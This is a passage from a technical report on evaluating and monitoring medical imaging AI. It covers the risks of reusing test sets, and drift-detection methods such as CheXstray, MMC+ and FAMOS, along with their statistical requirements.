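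Experience with reusing test sets outside medicine is fairly reassuring. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of everyday photographs on which developers had tested models for years. The models did worse on the new images, but little or none of the drop came from reuse, and models that had done better on the old set also did better on the new one. However, such test sets are much larger than Moscow's, typically holding at least 10,000 examples according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021).

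### Fresh images or less feedback

The safest remedy is to use new images for every test, but this is expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the number required. To measure the accuracy of T successive models to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all the results are that close, each test needs

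n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

new images. For five versions, a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 1,060 images per test, or 5,300 in total. The formula allows for the worst case, so fewer would often do. With 100 new images per test, it guarantees a margin of only 16 points.

If the tester uses new images for a later version, they should also run the old version on them, in case the new set is easier. An easier set could explain part of the improvement in one chest X-ray program, whose AUC rose from 0.74 on the first 100 X-rays to 0.86 on the second 100 after changes to the program.

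The other approach is to reuse the images but reveal less about the results. Gossmann and colleagues tested a method called Thresholdout, which comes from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. It works as follows:

1. The developer submits a model, and the tester calculates its accuracy on the training data and on the reference dataset.
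2. If the two differ by less than a set tolerance, the tester reports only the training accuracy, which the developer already knows.
3. If they differ by more, the tester reports the accuracy on the reference dataset with a small random error added.
4. Each report of the second kind uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the tester retires the dataset.

The tolerance also varies slightly at random, so a developer cannot work out exactly where it lies. In the example of the worthless programs, each would have a training accuracy of about 50%. With a tolerance of 10 points, about 96% would fall within it on the reference dataset, and the developer would learn almost nothing to combine in a vote.

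In the simulations, Thresholdout substantially reduced overfitting and made the reported results only slightly less certain. Gossmann and colleagues also extended some of Thresholdout's theoretical guarantees to the AUC. Thresholdout is harder to apply to a set as small as Moscow's, because a tolerance of 10 points would also hide a real shortfall of 9, which a regulator would want to know about.

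*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) offers procedures for smaller test sets. They treat successive updates as branches of a tree and adjust the statistical test for each update to allow for the earlier ones. The tester does not need to know how the AI works internally. The procedures suit a change control plan, where the main question is whether an update is acceptable and the developer does not need a detailed score.

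### Images withheld from developers in the United States

The US Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) collects images from many institutions and publishes most of them for developers to train on. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* describes how it withholds about 20% of each incoming batch for independent testing. MIDRC checks every patient's anonymous identifier against earlier batches and keeps all of that patient's images in the same set, either published or withheld. Otherwise an AI might do well on a test image partly because it had trained on another image of the same person. MIDRC also balances the two sets so that the withheld patients resemble the others demographically.

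MIDRC tests each product on the withheld images that suit its task. The pool grows with every batch, so a second test can use images that were not used in the first, and the pool is less likely to lose relevance as medicine changes. If MIDRC tested a developer repeatedly on the same images, secrecy alone would not be enough, since the developer of the 101 worthless programs never saw a label either. MIDRC would also need to limit the number of attempts or the detail of the results.

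*Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness* describes how MIDRC checked whether its data are representative. MIDRC compared all patients in its open collection with the 2020 US Census, and the COVID-19 patients among them with national case records from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It measured the differences with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence that Venugopal and colleagues plotted for a scanner. The distance is 1 if two distributions do not overlap. For example, if half of a population are women, a dataset with 60% women is at a distance of about 0.09 and one with 90% women is at about 0.38.

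This assessment covers the open images. The withheld images should give similar results because MIDRC balances the two sets, but that is an indirect check. A demographic match also doesn't guarantee that the images are typical. A collection could match the census perfectly and still contain no images from a scanner that half the country's hospitals use.

Moscow deliberately used an unrepresentative reference dataset, with equal numbers of women with and without pathology, so that 100 examinations would give a usable estimate of both sensitivity and specificity. But the share of flagged women who have the disease depends on how common it is among those tested. In the fifth test of Celsus, 91% of the women it flagged had pathology. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 1 woman in 100 has the disease, the figure would be about 11%.

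## Comparing live images with a stored baseline in CheXstray and FAMOS

Unlike Moscow's accuracy tests, baseline comparison does not need expert labels, so a computer can repeat it every day. CheXstray, a program for monitoring chest X-ray AI that researchers at Microsoft and Stanford University published in 2022, combines many such comparisons into one score. FAMOS, the Federated AI Monitoring Service, keeps its measures separate and also measures how often staff agree with the AI.

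### The X-rays and signals behind CheXstray

Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, used two public collections. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford. PadChest contains more than 160,000 images of about 67,000 patients at a Spanish hospital and, unlike many public collections, preserves the order in which they were taken. The team trained a neural network on frontal CheXpert images to recognise ten labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and retrained its final layers on PadChest. They split PadChest by date:

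- up to the end of 2012: 63,699 images for training
- 2013: 15,267 images for validation, which also served as the reference dataset
- 2014: 11,509 images that stood in for live ones

A random split would have hidden any change over time, because every group would have contained images from the same months. One change came from the labels, which a language program produced until early 2014, when radiologists began labelling the images by hand.

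CheXstray compares three kinds of signal. The first is metadata from the image header, such as the patient's age and sex, the direction of the X-ray beam, the scanner's manufacturer and the exposure. The second is a set of 128 numbers that summarizes the image. It comes from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image and then roughly rebuild it from the compressed version. These numbers can reflect changes in appearance that the header does not record. The third is the AI's raw output scores, rather than its flags.

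### How CheXstray calculates its score

1. Choose a reference dataset on which the AI's performance is known.
2. Each day, collect the examinations from the previous 30 days. This is the detection window. Skip the day if the window holds fewer than 150 examinations.
3. For each signal, measure the difference between the window and the reference dataset. CheXstray uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for continuous values and the chi-squared statistic for categories. Both depend on sample size, so it draws 2,500 examinations from the window at random, with repeats, and averages the results of 20 such draws.
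4. Standardise each difference. Subtract the signal's average difference in the 30-day windows of the reference year, then divide by its standard deviation in those windows.
5. Multiply each result by a weight and add them all up.

The total is called multi-modal concordance. CheXstray reverses the sign, so a lower score means more drift.

The table shows the calculation for three signals, with invented numbers.

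| Signal | Average difference in reference windows (standard deviation) | Difference this month | Standardised | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient age | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Image description | 0.08 (0.01) | 0.11 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Output scores | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.09 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The contributions add up to 3.3, so CheXstray would report −3.3. The image description has the largest raw difference, but standardising shows that the output scores have moved furthest from their usual range.

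Soin and colleagues derived the weights from labelled data by calculating how strongly each signal's difference correlated with the AI's AUC across windows. The AI performed well throughout 2013, so they added windows filled with cases it had handled badly.

### The drifts that Soin and colleagues introduced

In the first experiment, the team replaced every examination from 1 June 2014 with one from a pool of difficult cases. The hardest pool contained the quarter of healthy cases with the highest scores and the quarter of diseased cases with the lowest. Both the AUC and the combined score fell further with harder pools. With equal weights, the curves for the different pools were much harder to tell apart.

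This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The team had set the weights using difficult cases chosen in much the same way, so the weights already suited this kind of drift. They had also picked the cases by output score, which is one of the signals.

The second experiment simulated a failed filter that let side-view X-rays reach an AI trained only on frontal ones. When side views entered the stream, the AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the combined score fell to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUC was about 0.75 and the score about −8.

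For the third experiment, the team added X-rays of children from a collection without metadata, at first three for every original image. The combined score, now based only on the image descriptions and output scores, dropped sharply, while the AUC for pneumonia fell much less. Soin and colleagues still consider an alarm appropriate here, because regulators do not usually clear such AI for children.

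All three changes were abrupt and large. The unaltered 2014 images showed no visible drift, which Soin and colleagues attribute to how PadChest was curated. They judged the match between score and AUC from plots and reported no correlation coefficient. Even so, the conference version, *CheXstray* (2023), calls the method "a strong proxy for ground truth performance".

### A revised score and the start of the pandemic

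Some of the same researchers later withdrew that claim. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, acknowledge that relying only on such a score can be ineffective with real data, and cite *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. Their revised version, MMC+, differs from CheXstray in several ways:

- It measures the size of a shift with distances between distributions, which depend less on the number of images than test statistics do.
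- It subtracts the difference that chance alone produces between two random samples of the reference dataset, each as large as the window.
- It reports a range of uncertainty around the score.
- A ready-made image model, MedImageInsight, replaces the autoencoder, so hospitals do not have to train their own.
- A higher score now means more drift.

The image model has to stay fixed, like the reference dataset. If a hospital retrained it, the new descriptions would not be comparable with the stored ones.

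Merkow and colleagues tested MMC+ on 90,581 chest X-ray examinations, all they could retrieve from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. They trained an AI on the first three months of examinations to detect nine findings, and used October to December 2019 as the reference. A language model extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports.

The alert threshold was set at 10 before the search for drift began. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance that any quantity lies more than T standard deviations above its average is at most 1/(1 + T²), whatever its distribution. For a false-alarm limit of 1%, T is about 9.95, which rounds to 10. The calculation assumes that the combined score has a standard deviation of 1.

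The score rose quickly from mid-March 2020, after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March, and never returned to its earlier level. It stayed below the threshold for the first 27 daily windows after the declaration, so it crossed it around 6 April. Most X-rays in each early window were still from before the emergency.

There were no false alarms in the 234 windows before the declaration, but this is limited evidence that false alarms are rare. Judging by their number, the windows began in July 2019, so they include the reference period. Only 69 ended after it, and because neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days, these amount to little more than two separate months.

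A high score meant that performance had probably changed, but not necessarily for the worse. When the score was below 10, the AUC for an enlarged heart was within three standard deviations of its reference average in 71% of windows. When the score was above 10, the AUC was within that range in only 5% of windows, because it had fallen. For lung opacity, the share dropped from 83% to 10%, yet the AI had become better at detecting it from May 2020. The AUC for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, had varied so much in the reference period that it never left its range.

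### What FAMOS measured in Leeds and Glasgow

Newton's Tree, a London company, makes FAMOS, and its staff took part in the evaluation. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) installed the system at two British health organisations, as described in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. It was also a test case in the sandbox run by the UK device regulator, the MHRA, whose *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) names the sites as Leeds and Glasgow and the makers of the AI products as Qure.ai and Annalise.

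"Federated" means that each site does the calculations on its own network, so the X-rays stay there and only summaries without patient details leave. Hospital staff can see trends for every AI they use and look into individual results. A manufacturer sees anonymised trends for its own product at every site, and a regulator sees combined trends across products and sites. A manufacturer can therefore notice when its AI has changed at only one hospital, but it has to ask that hospital for the images to find out why.

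Luis and colleagues call the study "in silico" because they ran stored X-rays through the AI as though they were arriving live. The two sites processed 898 and 564 images, and results reached the dashboard after 20 seconds on average. FAMOS deletes raw data after 30 days, and the team did not extract the second site's data in time, so the results for images and AI outputs come only from the first site.

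FAMOS used a general image model to describe each X-ray, reduced each description to 27 numbers and calculated how far each X-ray lay from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays as outliers. The team had set the cut-off using the same 898 images, at roughly the distance that the most unusual 10% exceed, so the method was bound to flag just under 10% of them. The flags were still useful for quality control. Of the 66 outliers in the published breakdown, 43 involved poor positioning, 12 had artefacts and 16 showed implants or medical devices, which a new X-ray would not remove.

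Soin and colleagues point out that finding outliers is a different task from detecting drift. If a scanner update makes every image slightly brighter, there may be no outliers among the new images. To detect the change, FAMOS would have to compare recent images with a set from before the update.

FAMOS uses a baseline for the AI's outputs, estimating from baseline cases how likely the AI is to report each finding for a patient of a given age and sex. It then uses a type of control chart to accumulate evidence that the odds of the AI reporting a finding have doubled or halved. If the expected rate is 20%, doubling the odds raises it to 33% and halving them lowers it to 11%.

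The charts signalled four changes. One product reported more cases of a type of lung opacity and fewer of two abnormalities of the aorta, and the other reported more masses in the central chest. All four could be false alarms. Each chart had about a 5% chance of signalling if nothing had changed, so 80 charts (40 findings in two directions) would produce four signals on average. Luis and colleagues do not say how many charts they used, but they acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance.

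The third measure was agreement between staff and the AI. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's results for 180 X-rays in ten sessions. Agreement was stable in Leeds. In Glasgow, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. *Newton's Tree's Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, an entry in a UK government catalogue, presents rising agreement as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer uncritically, and the MHRA described the early Glasgow results as over-reliance. The interpretation in the published study is more cautious. Without ground truth, over-reliance cannot be distinguished from justified trust, and no individual reader crossed the control limits. The Glasgow readers were also trainees who fitted the work around clinical duties, including night shifts, which might have affected their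 answers.

The study introduced no faults, so it cannot show what share of real changes FAMOS would detect or how quickly. Neither AI product received an update during the study. The X-rays were sampled to include enough patients of each type, so they did not reproduce a hospital's normal flow. Luis and colleagues did not test what staff would do after an alarm. The study does show that the system can run inside two hospital networks, and the lost data exposed a design fault that a laboratory test might have missed.

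### Choosing the window

A short window shows a sudden change sooner, while a long window is better at revealing a small, lasting change. Suppose a department takes 20 X-rays a day and its AI normally flags 10% of them. The table shows the rise in each window's flag rate, followed in brackets by that rise divided by the standard error (the typical chance variation).

| Window | Ten days after a jump from 10% to 20% | After a lasting rise from 10% to 12% has filled the window |
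|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 6.7 points (3.8) | 2 points (1.2) |
| 30 days | 3.3 points (2.7) | 2 points (1.6) |
| 45 days | 2.2 points (2.2) | 2 points (2.0) |

Merkow and colleagues found the same trade-off when they repeated their test with 15-day and 45-day windows. A hospital could run a short and a long window together, but this would increase the chance of a false alarm.

The right window length depends on how many images a site takes, since a drift test needs enough of them to be reliable. After the pandemic began, one outpatient operating room at Massachusetts General had so few examinations that the score's uncertainty widened, and then it had no data for 50 days. Its images showed no lasting drift afterwards, while the emergency department's score rose and stayed high, a difference that a single score for the whole hospital would have hidden.

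### Choosing the weights

In MMC+, the metadata, image descriptions and output scores each carry a third of the total weight. Within the metadata, a signal gets more weight if it correlated with the AI's AUC during the reference period. This works badly for a signal that hardly varied during that period.

For example, the share of X-rays taken with the beam passing from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40% in about June 2020. The heart looks larger on these images, and the AI became markedly worse at recognising an enlarged one. But beam direction had a weight of only 0.0008. By the published formula, a rise from 20% to 40% is about 35 standard deviations outside the usual range, yet it adds only about 0.03 to a score that must reach 10 to raise an alarm. The score was high anyway because other signals had changed. At a hospital where only the beam direction changed, the metadata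 would have added almost nothing to the score. Staff therefore need to see the individual signals as well as the total.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that no set of weights suits every purpose. The researchers applied 30 alterations, such as blur and changes in brightness, to X-rays and ran the altered images through two public AI models. A monitor that tracked the models' internal descriptions of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and one that tracked their outputs did so in 52%. In six further tests, the researchers altered the internal descriptions directly, in ways that the models' final layer ignores. The first monitor raised an alarm every time, although the outputs had not changed.

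That favours giving more weight to the outputs, and the average output probability best predicted increases in the Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the truth. But a measure based on the internal descriptions best predicted falls in AUC, so a hospital would first have to decide which kind of error matters most. Both models performed below the minimum the team had set in advance, so the percentages may not apply to commercial products.

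### Choosing the baseline period

A manufacturer's training data are available before installation but may differ from local images from the start. Images from a hospital's first months of use reflect its own scanners and patients, but a short baseline can miss seasonal variation. Merkow and colleagues used October to December, which includes no summer patients. CheXstray's baseline covers a full year, but the seasonal variation widens the range that counts as normal and makes small drifts harder to detect.

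The baseline images also have to come from the right hospital. In Glasgow, the X-rays formed four clusters, which the MHRA thinks probably correspond to the four hospitals that supplied them. If one of those hospitals replaced its scanners, its new images might still fall within the range of a baseline pooled from all four.

*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* reports that, in a simulated breast cancer network, an adaptive reference worked best for sites with no history of their own, with an F1 score of 74.3%. This makes it a reasonable stopgap for a new site until the site has collected a fixed baseline.

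The greater danger with local data is that something may already be wrong when the hospital collects them. Suppose an AI flagged 10% of chest X-rays for pneumonia in the manufacturer's tests, but a fault in image conversion at a new hospital reduces this to 6%. If the hospital uses its first three months of data as the baseline, the monitoring system will treat 6% as normal. It will detect no drift while the fault lasts, and will raise an alarm when an engineer repairs it.

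A comparison with the manufacturer's data would have shown the gap at once, but the gap might only mean that the hospital has fewer patients with pneumonia. To find out, staff could repeat the test with the conversion step included, or ask radiologists to label a sample of local X-rays before the baseline is set.

Something similar happened in the Massachusetts data. Merkow and colleagues showed that a hospital could recalibrate MMC+ once its images had settled into a new pattern. They replaced the 2019 reference with X-rays from October to December 2020, and from January 2021 the score was back in its normal range. They had changed only the monitor, although they describe this as restoring the model's stability. The model's AUC for an enlarged heart had fallen in 2020 and remained low to the end of the study. They advise auditing the AI and correcting any problem before recalibrating, but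 they skipped that step in the experiment. A second score, still calculated against the 2019 reference, would have stayed above the threshold.

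## How many images a drift test needs: chest X-rays and retinal photographs

A baseline comparison can detect a change only after enough new images have arrived. Suppose an AI flags 10% of the images in a reference dataset and, after some change, 15% of new images. With equal numbers of reference and new images and a 5% false-alarm limit, a test needs about 680 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the flag rate rises only to 12.5%, the test needs about 2,500 of each, because halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number of images required. A larger reference dataset reduces the number of new images needed, but even with an unlimited one, the test would need about 400 new images to detect the rise to 15%.

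These figures apply to a single yes-or-no measure. A change in real images may affect hundreds of the features a test measures or almost none, so researchers have to find out by experiment how many images they need.

### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults. Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system near Toronto, had taken them between January 2016 and December 2020. The team fine-tuned a public neural network on 10,000 of the earliest X-rays to recognise 14 findings, and a language program extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports. They then compared three drift detectors:

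- The first uses an autoencoder, which compresses each X-ray into 512 numbers that describe the image.
- The second, called black box shift detection, uses only the AI's 14 output scores.
- The third joins the two lists of numbers.

All three then apply the same two-sample test, maximum mean discrepancy. It compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, an image should resemble those in the other set about as much as those in its own.

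To test for drift during the pandemic, the team compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from another that began 30 days after the first ended. When a period had too few X-rays, they lengthened it. The combined detector raised one alarm after COVID-19 arrived and another after the first wave ended, both with a delay. The AI's average AUC hardly changed over the same months.

The second alarm occurred because the reference moved forward in time. By the end of the first wave, the reference contained pandemic X-rays, so the return to normal counted as a change. A fixed reference from 2019 would have shown the images moving away from normal and then back towards it.

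The steady AUC does not rule out a drop in performance. The 14 findings did not include COVID-19, so the AUC could not show whether the AI dealt correctly with the new disease. Averaging can also hide changes in individual findings. If the AUC for one finding falls by 0.14 and the other 13 stay the same, the average falls by only 0.01. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospitals, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings changed more. Merkow and colleagues, who tracked findings separately in Massachusetts, saw the AI get worse at one finding and better at another during the pandemic.

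The team also simulated changes in the mix of patients. They drew 4,000 reference X-rays and 4,000 "new" ones in the same way, then replaced between 5% and 50% of the new set with X-rays from a single group. The table shows when the combined detector raised an alarm.

| Group added | Share of the new set replaced | Group's share before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–35 | 5% | 6% to 11% |
| Aged 65 or over | 30% | 62% to 73% |
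| Inpatients | 30% | 57% to 70% |

Most X-rays already came from patients aged 65 or over, so when older patients were added, many of them replaced other older patients. For the same share of X-rays replaced, the shift towards younger patients was therefore about 2.5 times as large as the shift towards older ones. This explains only part of the difference between the age groups, because the detector was six times as sensitive to the shift towards younger patients. A group's rarity also can't be the whole explanation because the detectors were better at finding extra inpatients (57% of patients) than extra outpatients (19%). Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern, and they worry that a monitor might protect some groups better than others.

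Adding X-rays of men was harder to detect. With 4,000 images in each set, the p-value fell below 0.05 only when men's X-rays replaced 40% of the new set. If half the patients were men initially, that would raise their share to 70%. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when men's X-rays replaced half of the new set. Yet 500 images had been enough to detect the pandemic's effect, which changed both the diseases on the X-rays and the patients who came to hospital.

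### Retinal photographs and a classifier that looks for differences

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated how a manufacturer might monitor an AI for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They used 130,486 retinal photographs of 31,805 patients from EyePACS, a Californian company. They trained an AI to grade the disease from 0 to 4, where grade 2 or above means the patient needs a referral. It detected these referable cases with 66% sensitivity and 98% specificity. They acknowledge that it would not be fit for clinical use as it stands, but they needed it only to study drift.

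Their most successful method was a classifier-based test, which works as follows:

1. Collect reference photographs and new photographs, and divide each collection into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a neural network on the training parts to tell reference photographs from new ones. This requires no disease labels.
3. Run the network on the test parts and calculate the difference between the two average scores.
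4. Shuffle the test photographs between the two groups many times, to see how often chance produces a difference that large.

If nothing has changed, the network has nothing useful to learn and the averages differ only by chance. If something has changed, the network can detect differences that nobody thought to measure.

The second method, a deep kernel test, trains a network to make the maximum mean discrepancy between the two collections as large as possible. This test needed so much memory that the team shrank the photographs from 512 to 96 pixels across. The third method applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the AI's probability for each of the five grades, with a significance level of 1% for each test. It needs no training on new photographs.

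To simulate drift, the team drew all the new photographs from a single subgroup. With 1,000 training photographs from each side, the classifier-based test had these detection rates:

| New photographs come only from | 10 test photographs | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye conditions | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The lowest usable quality grade | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
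| Women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The rates for women are no better than the false-alarm rate. With 30,000 training photographs from each side and 500 test photographs, the detection rate reached 79%. Neither of the other methods could detect this change. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph either.

Detection also depended on the choice of network. When Koch and colleagues replaced the 50-layer network with a small one, the detection rate for lower image quality fell from 100% to 18% at 500 test photographs. The deep kernel test reached 42%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did well when the change affected the AI's answers. With 100 photographs, it detected the switch to patients with other eye conditions every time.

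These numbers are a best case for a hospital, because its patients are unlikely to change suddenly to a group who all have other eye conditions. When the team made lower-quality photographs more common without removing the rest, detection rates fell, especially for the two weaker methods.

### Whether a change in the images predicts a loss of accuracy

The retinal experiment lets us directly compare how easily a test detects a change with how much that change affects the AI. Across all patients, sensitivity was 66% and specificity was 98%.

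| New photographs come only from | Sensitivity | Specificity | Training photographs per side | Detection rate with 500 test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 54% | 99% | 100 | 100% |
| The lowest usable quality grade | 66% | 97% | 500 | 100% |
| Patients with other eye conditions | 82% | 96% | 500 | 100% |
| Latin American patients | 66% | 98% | 2,000 | Close to 100% |
| Women | 66% | 98% | 30,000 | 79% |

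The test detected the first three changes every time and would have raised the same alarm for each, although the AI's sensitivity fell by 12 percentage points in one, stayed the same in another and rose by 16 points in the third. An increase in the share of Latin American patients was hard to detect because they already made up about 70% of the reference dataset, which is also why the AI's results for them were close to its overall results.

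In a starker example from pathology, *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested an unchanged AI that recognises tumours in small patches of microscope images. The study compared a reference dataset from three hospitals with the same type of scanner to images from two hospitals that each used a different type. By one measure, Mahalanobis distance, the shift was about 130 times the ordinary variation within the reference dataset at the first hospital and about 270 times at the second. The AUC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the second, despite the larger shift.

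Badea and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such harmless shifts. A neural network converts an image into many numbers, which its final layer uses to compute the output scores. For their typical alteration to a chest X-ray, 86–87% of the change in these numbers lay in directions that do not affect the scores. A detector that compares the numbers still responds to all of the change.

Harmless alarms also occur outside imaging. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, used to predict which chronically ill patients would need hospital care. In 2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test, but the model gave that test too little weight for the shift to matter much. On four tabular datasets in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), including one on hospital readmission for diabetes, every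 general shift detector easily distinguished old data from new. Yet accuracy fell by less than the study's limit for harm, about 5 percentage points.

The opposite failure, a harmful change that triggers no alarm, is more dangerous. Suppose that 8 in 1,000 women at screening have cancer, and that a new image-processing step erases the signs the AI uses to recognise it but changes nothing else. Sensitivity could fall to zero. But the scores of at most 0.8% of women would change, so the gap that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures could not exceed 0.008. With 1,000 examinations in each set, the gap has to exceed about 0.06 to be significant. A gap of 0.008 would be significant only with about 58,000 examinations in each set.

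In an experiment, Badea and colleagues changed two neural networks' internal descriptions of chest X-rays by just enough to raise all five output scores by a fixed amount. A monitor that compared the descriptions raised no alarm in any of six tests. In the four tests with the larger increases, the AI's probabilities became less accurate, and a monitor that compared the outputs detected all four changes. A scanner upgrade that moves every score a little, as one did in Scotland, could have a similar effect.

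### What to do when labels are missing

Kore and colleagues conclude from the steady AUC that measuring performance is a poor way to detect drift. Their result also means that a hospital can't rely on drift detection to measure performance. They see an alarm mainly as a reason to pay for new labels and test the AI again, and Dombrowski and colleagues likewise call for re-evaluation whenever a monitor detects drift. Labeling images only after an alarm saves money, but it will miss harmful changes that don't trigger an alarm, so a hospital also needs to label a small sample at regular intervals.

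Drift detection can show when a test sample no longer matches a hospital's patients. Suppose an AI makes errors on 10% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women, matching its patient mix. The measured error rate is 11%. If the patients change to 90% women, the true rate rises to 19%, but the monthly sample still gives 11%. A fixed reference dataset can become outdated in the same way.

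Output scores may give earlier warning of harm than the images do. Guan and Zhou measure confidence as twice the average distance of the scores from 0.5, so a score of 0.9 counts as 0.8 and a score of 0.47 as 0.06. Confidence fell at the hospital where the AUC collapsed and rose at the other. They checked 20 batches of images from each hospital, but batches from the same hospital are not independent, so the evidence amounts to two cases. The measure would also miss a fault that pushed every score down to 0.01, because confidence would rise to 0.98 while the AI missed every tumour.

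*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes training a second model to predict which cases the first will get wrong, and raising an alarm when the predicted errors increase. The second model only has to separate likely errors from unlikely ones, which is easier than predicting the exact size of each error. But without new labels, nobody can be sure it still works after the data change. Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version on chest X-rays, but their second model explained only 6–8% of the variation in errors, too little to test the method fairly.

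A hospital can also estimate the effect of a change before it happens. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulates how existing images would look if they came from another scanner or from a patient of the other sex, then measures the AI's performance on the simulated images. On chest X-rays, the simulated changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional alteration, a change in sharpness. Changes of scanner affected performance more than changes in patients did, and more predictably, which is a reason to investigate a scanner alarm first. Before installing a new scanner, staff could also test the AI on simulated versions of the images in a labelled reference dataset.

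### Telling more disease from different-looking images

After an alarm, the right response depends on the cause. If the disease has become more common, recalibrating the AI's outputs may be enough. The same recalibration could do harm if a new scanner has altered the images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a way to tell the two apart without labels for the new images:

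1. Compare the AI's outputs for the new images with those for the reference dataset, and separately compare descriptions of the images themselves. Continue if either comparison finds a difference.
2. Estimate from the AI's outputs how common the disease is among the new images.
3. Resample the reference dataset to match. If 10% of its patients have pneumonia and the estimate is 20%, draw a new version in which 20% do.
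4. Compare the image descriptions again. If the difference has gone, the cause is a change in how common the disease is.
5. If a difference remains, the images have changed. Compare the outputs again as well. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, both the images and the frequency of disease have changed.

The third step requires a labelled reference dataset, although simply detecting drift does not.

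In the first step, comparing the images and comparing the outputs complement each other. On mammograms, comparing the outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes with 250 new examinations, while most ways of comparing the images detected at least 80%. For changes in how common a disease was, comparing the outputs did much better, and comparing the images detected fewer than half.

The choice of network used to describe the images made a large difference. The best networks were trained on unlabeled images, and one of them only on everyday photographs. With 1,000 new chest X-rays, these networks detected every change in the sex ratio that Roschewitz and colleagues tried, including a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%. Kore and colleagues had needed 4,000 X-rays to detect a change of about that size. The hospitals and reference datasets also differed between the two studies, so the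 networks may not account for all of the improvement.

The team tested the full procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, repeating each test 200 times. It correctly identified a change in disease frequency 85% of the time with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. It identified scanner changes 89% of the time on average with 500 chest X-rays or retinal photographs, or 250 mammography examinations. For mixed changes, the average was 85% even with 1,000 images, and the rate was only 75% for chest X-rays from one collection when both the sex ratio and the frequency of pneumonia had changed.

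The estimate of disease frequency is a weak point because it depends on the AI's own scores. After the Scottish upgrade, Mia's scores rose although cancer had not become more common, so the procedure might have overestimated the number of cancers and reported a mixed change. It also can't distinguish a new scanner from a change in patients, so Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding data from the image headers.

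The procedure also does not look for concept drift, since detecting it requires correct answers for new cases. When these are available, the method in *WATCH* (2025) runs one monitor on the inputs alone and another on the inputs together with the correct answers. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is a large change in the inputs. If only the second does, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed.

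### How long a department would have to wait

The table converts these sample sizes into waiting times for departments that read 50 and 500 images a day, seven days a week. It assumes that the whole change happens overnight and that the reference dataset already exists. For the classifier-based test, the total includes the new photographs needed for training.

| Change to detect | New images | 50 a day | 500 a day |
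|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs too poor to interpret (Koch and colleagues) | 150 | 3 days | Less than a day |
| Retinal photographs of lower but usable quality (Koch and colleagues) | 1,000 | 20 days | 2 days |
| Change in disease frequency, correctly identified 95% of the time (Roschewitz and colleagues) | 1,000 | 20 days | 2 days |
| Men's chest X-rays replace 40% of the total (Kore and colleagues) | 4,000 | 80 days | 8 days |
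| Retinal photographs only of women, detected 79% of the time (Koch and colleagues) | 30,500 | 20 months | 2 months |
| Cancers invisible to the AI, in the screening example above | 58,000 | More than 3 years | 4 months |

Counting images can make a sample look larger than it is. The retinal collection has about four photographs per patient, so 1,000 photographs come from only about 250 people. A test that treats photographs of the same person as independent can raise false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided this with mammograms by keeping all four images from an examination together when they shuffled the data.

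A small department can shorten the wait by choosing a test that needs no training on new images. It could also pool its images with those of other hospitals, but a fault at one site would then be harder to detect.

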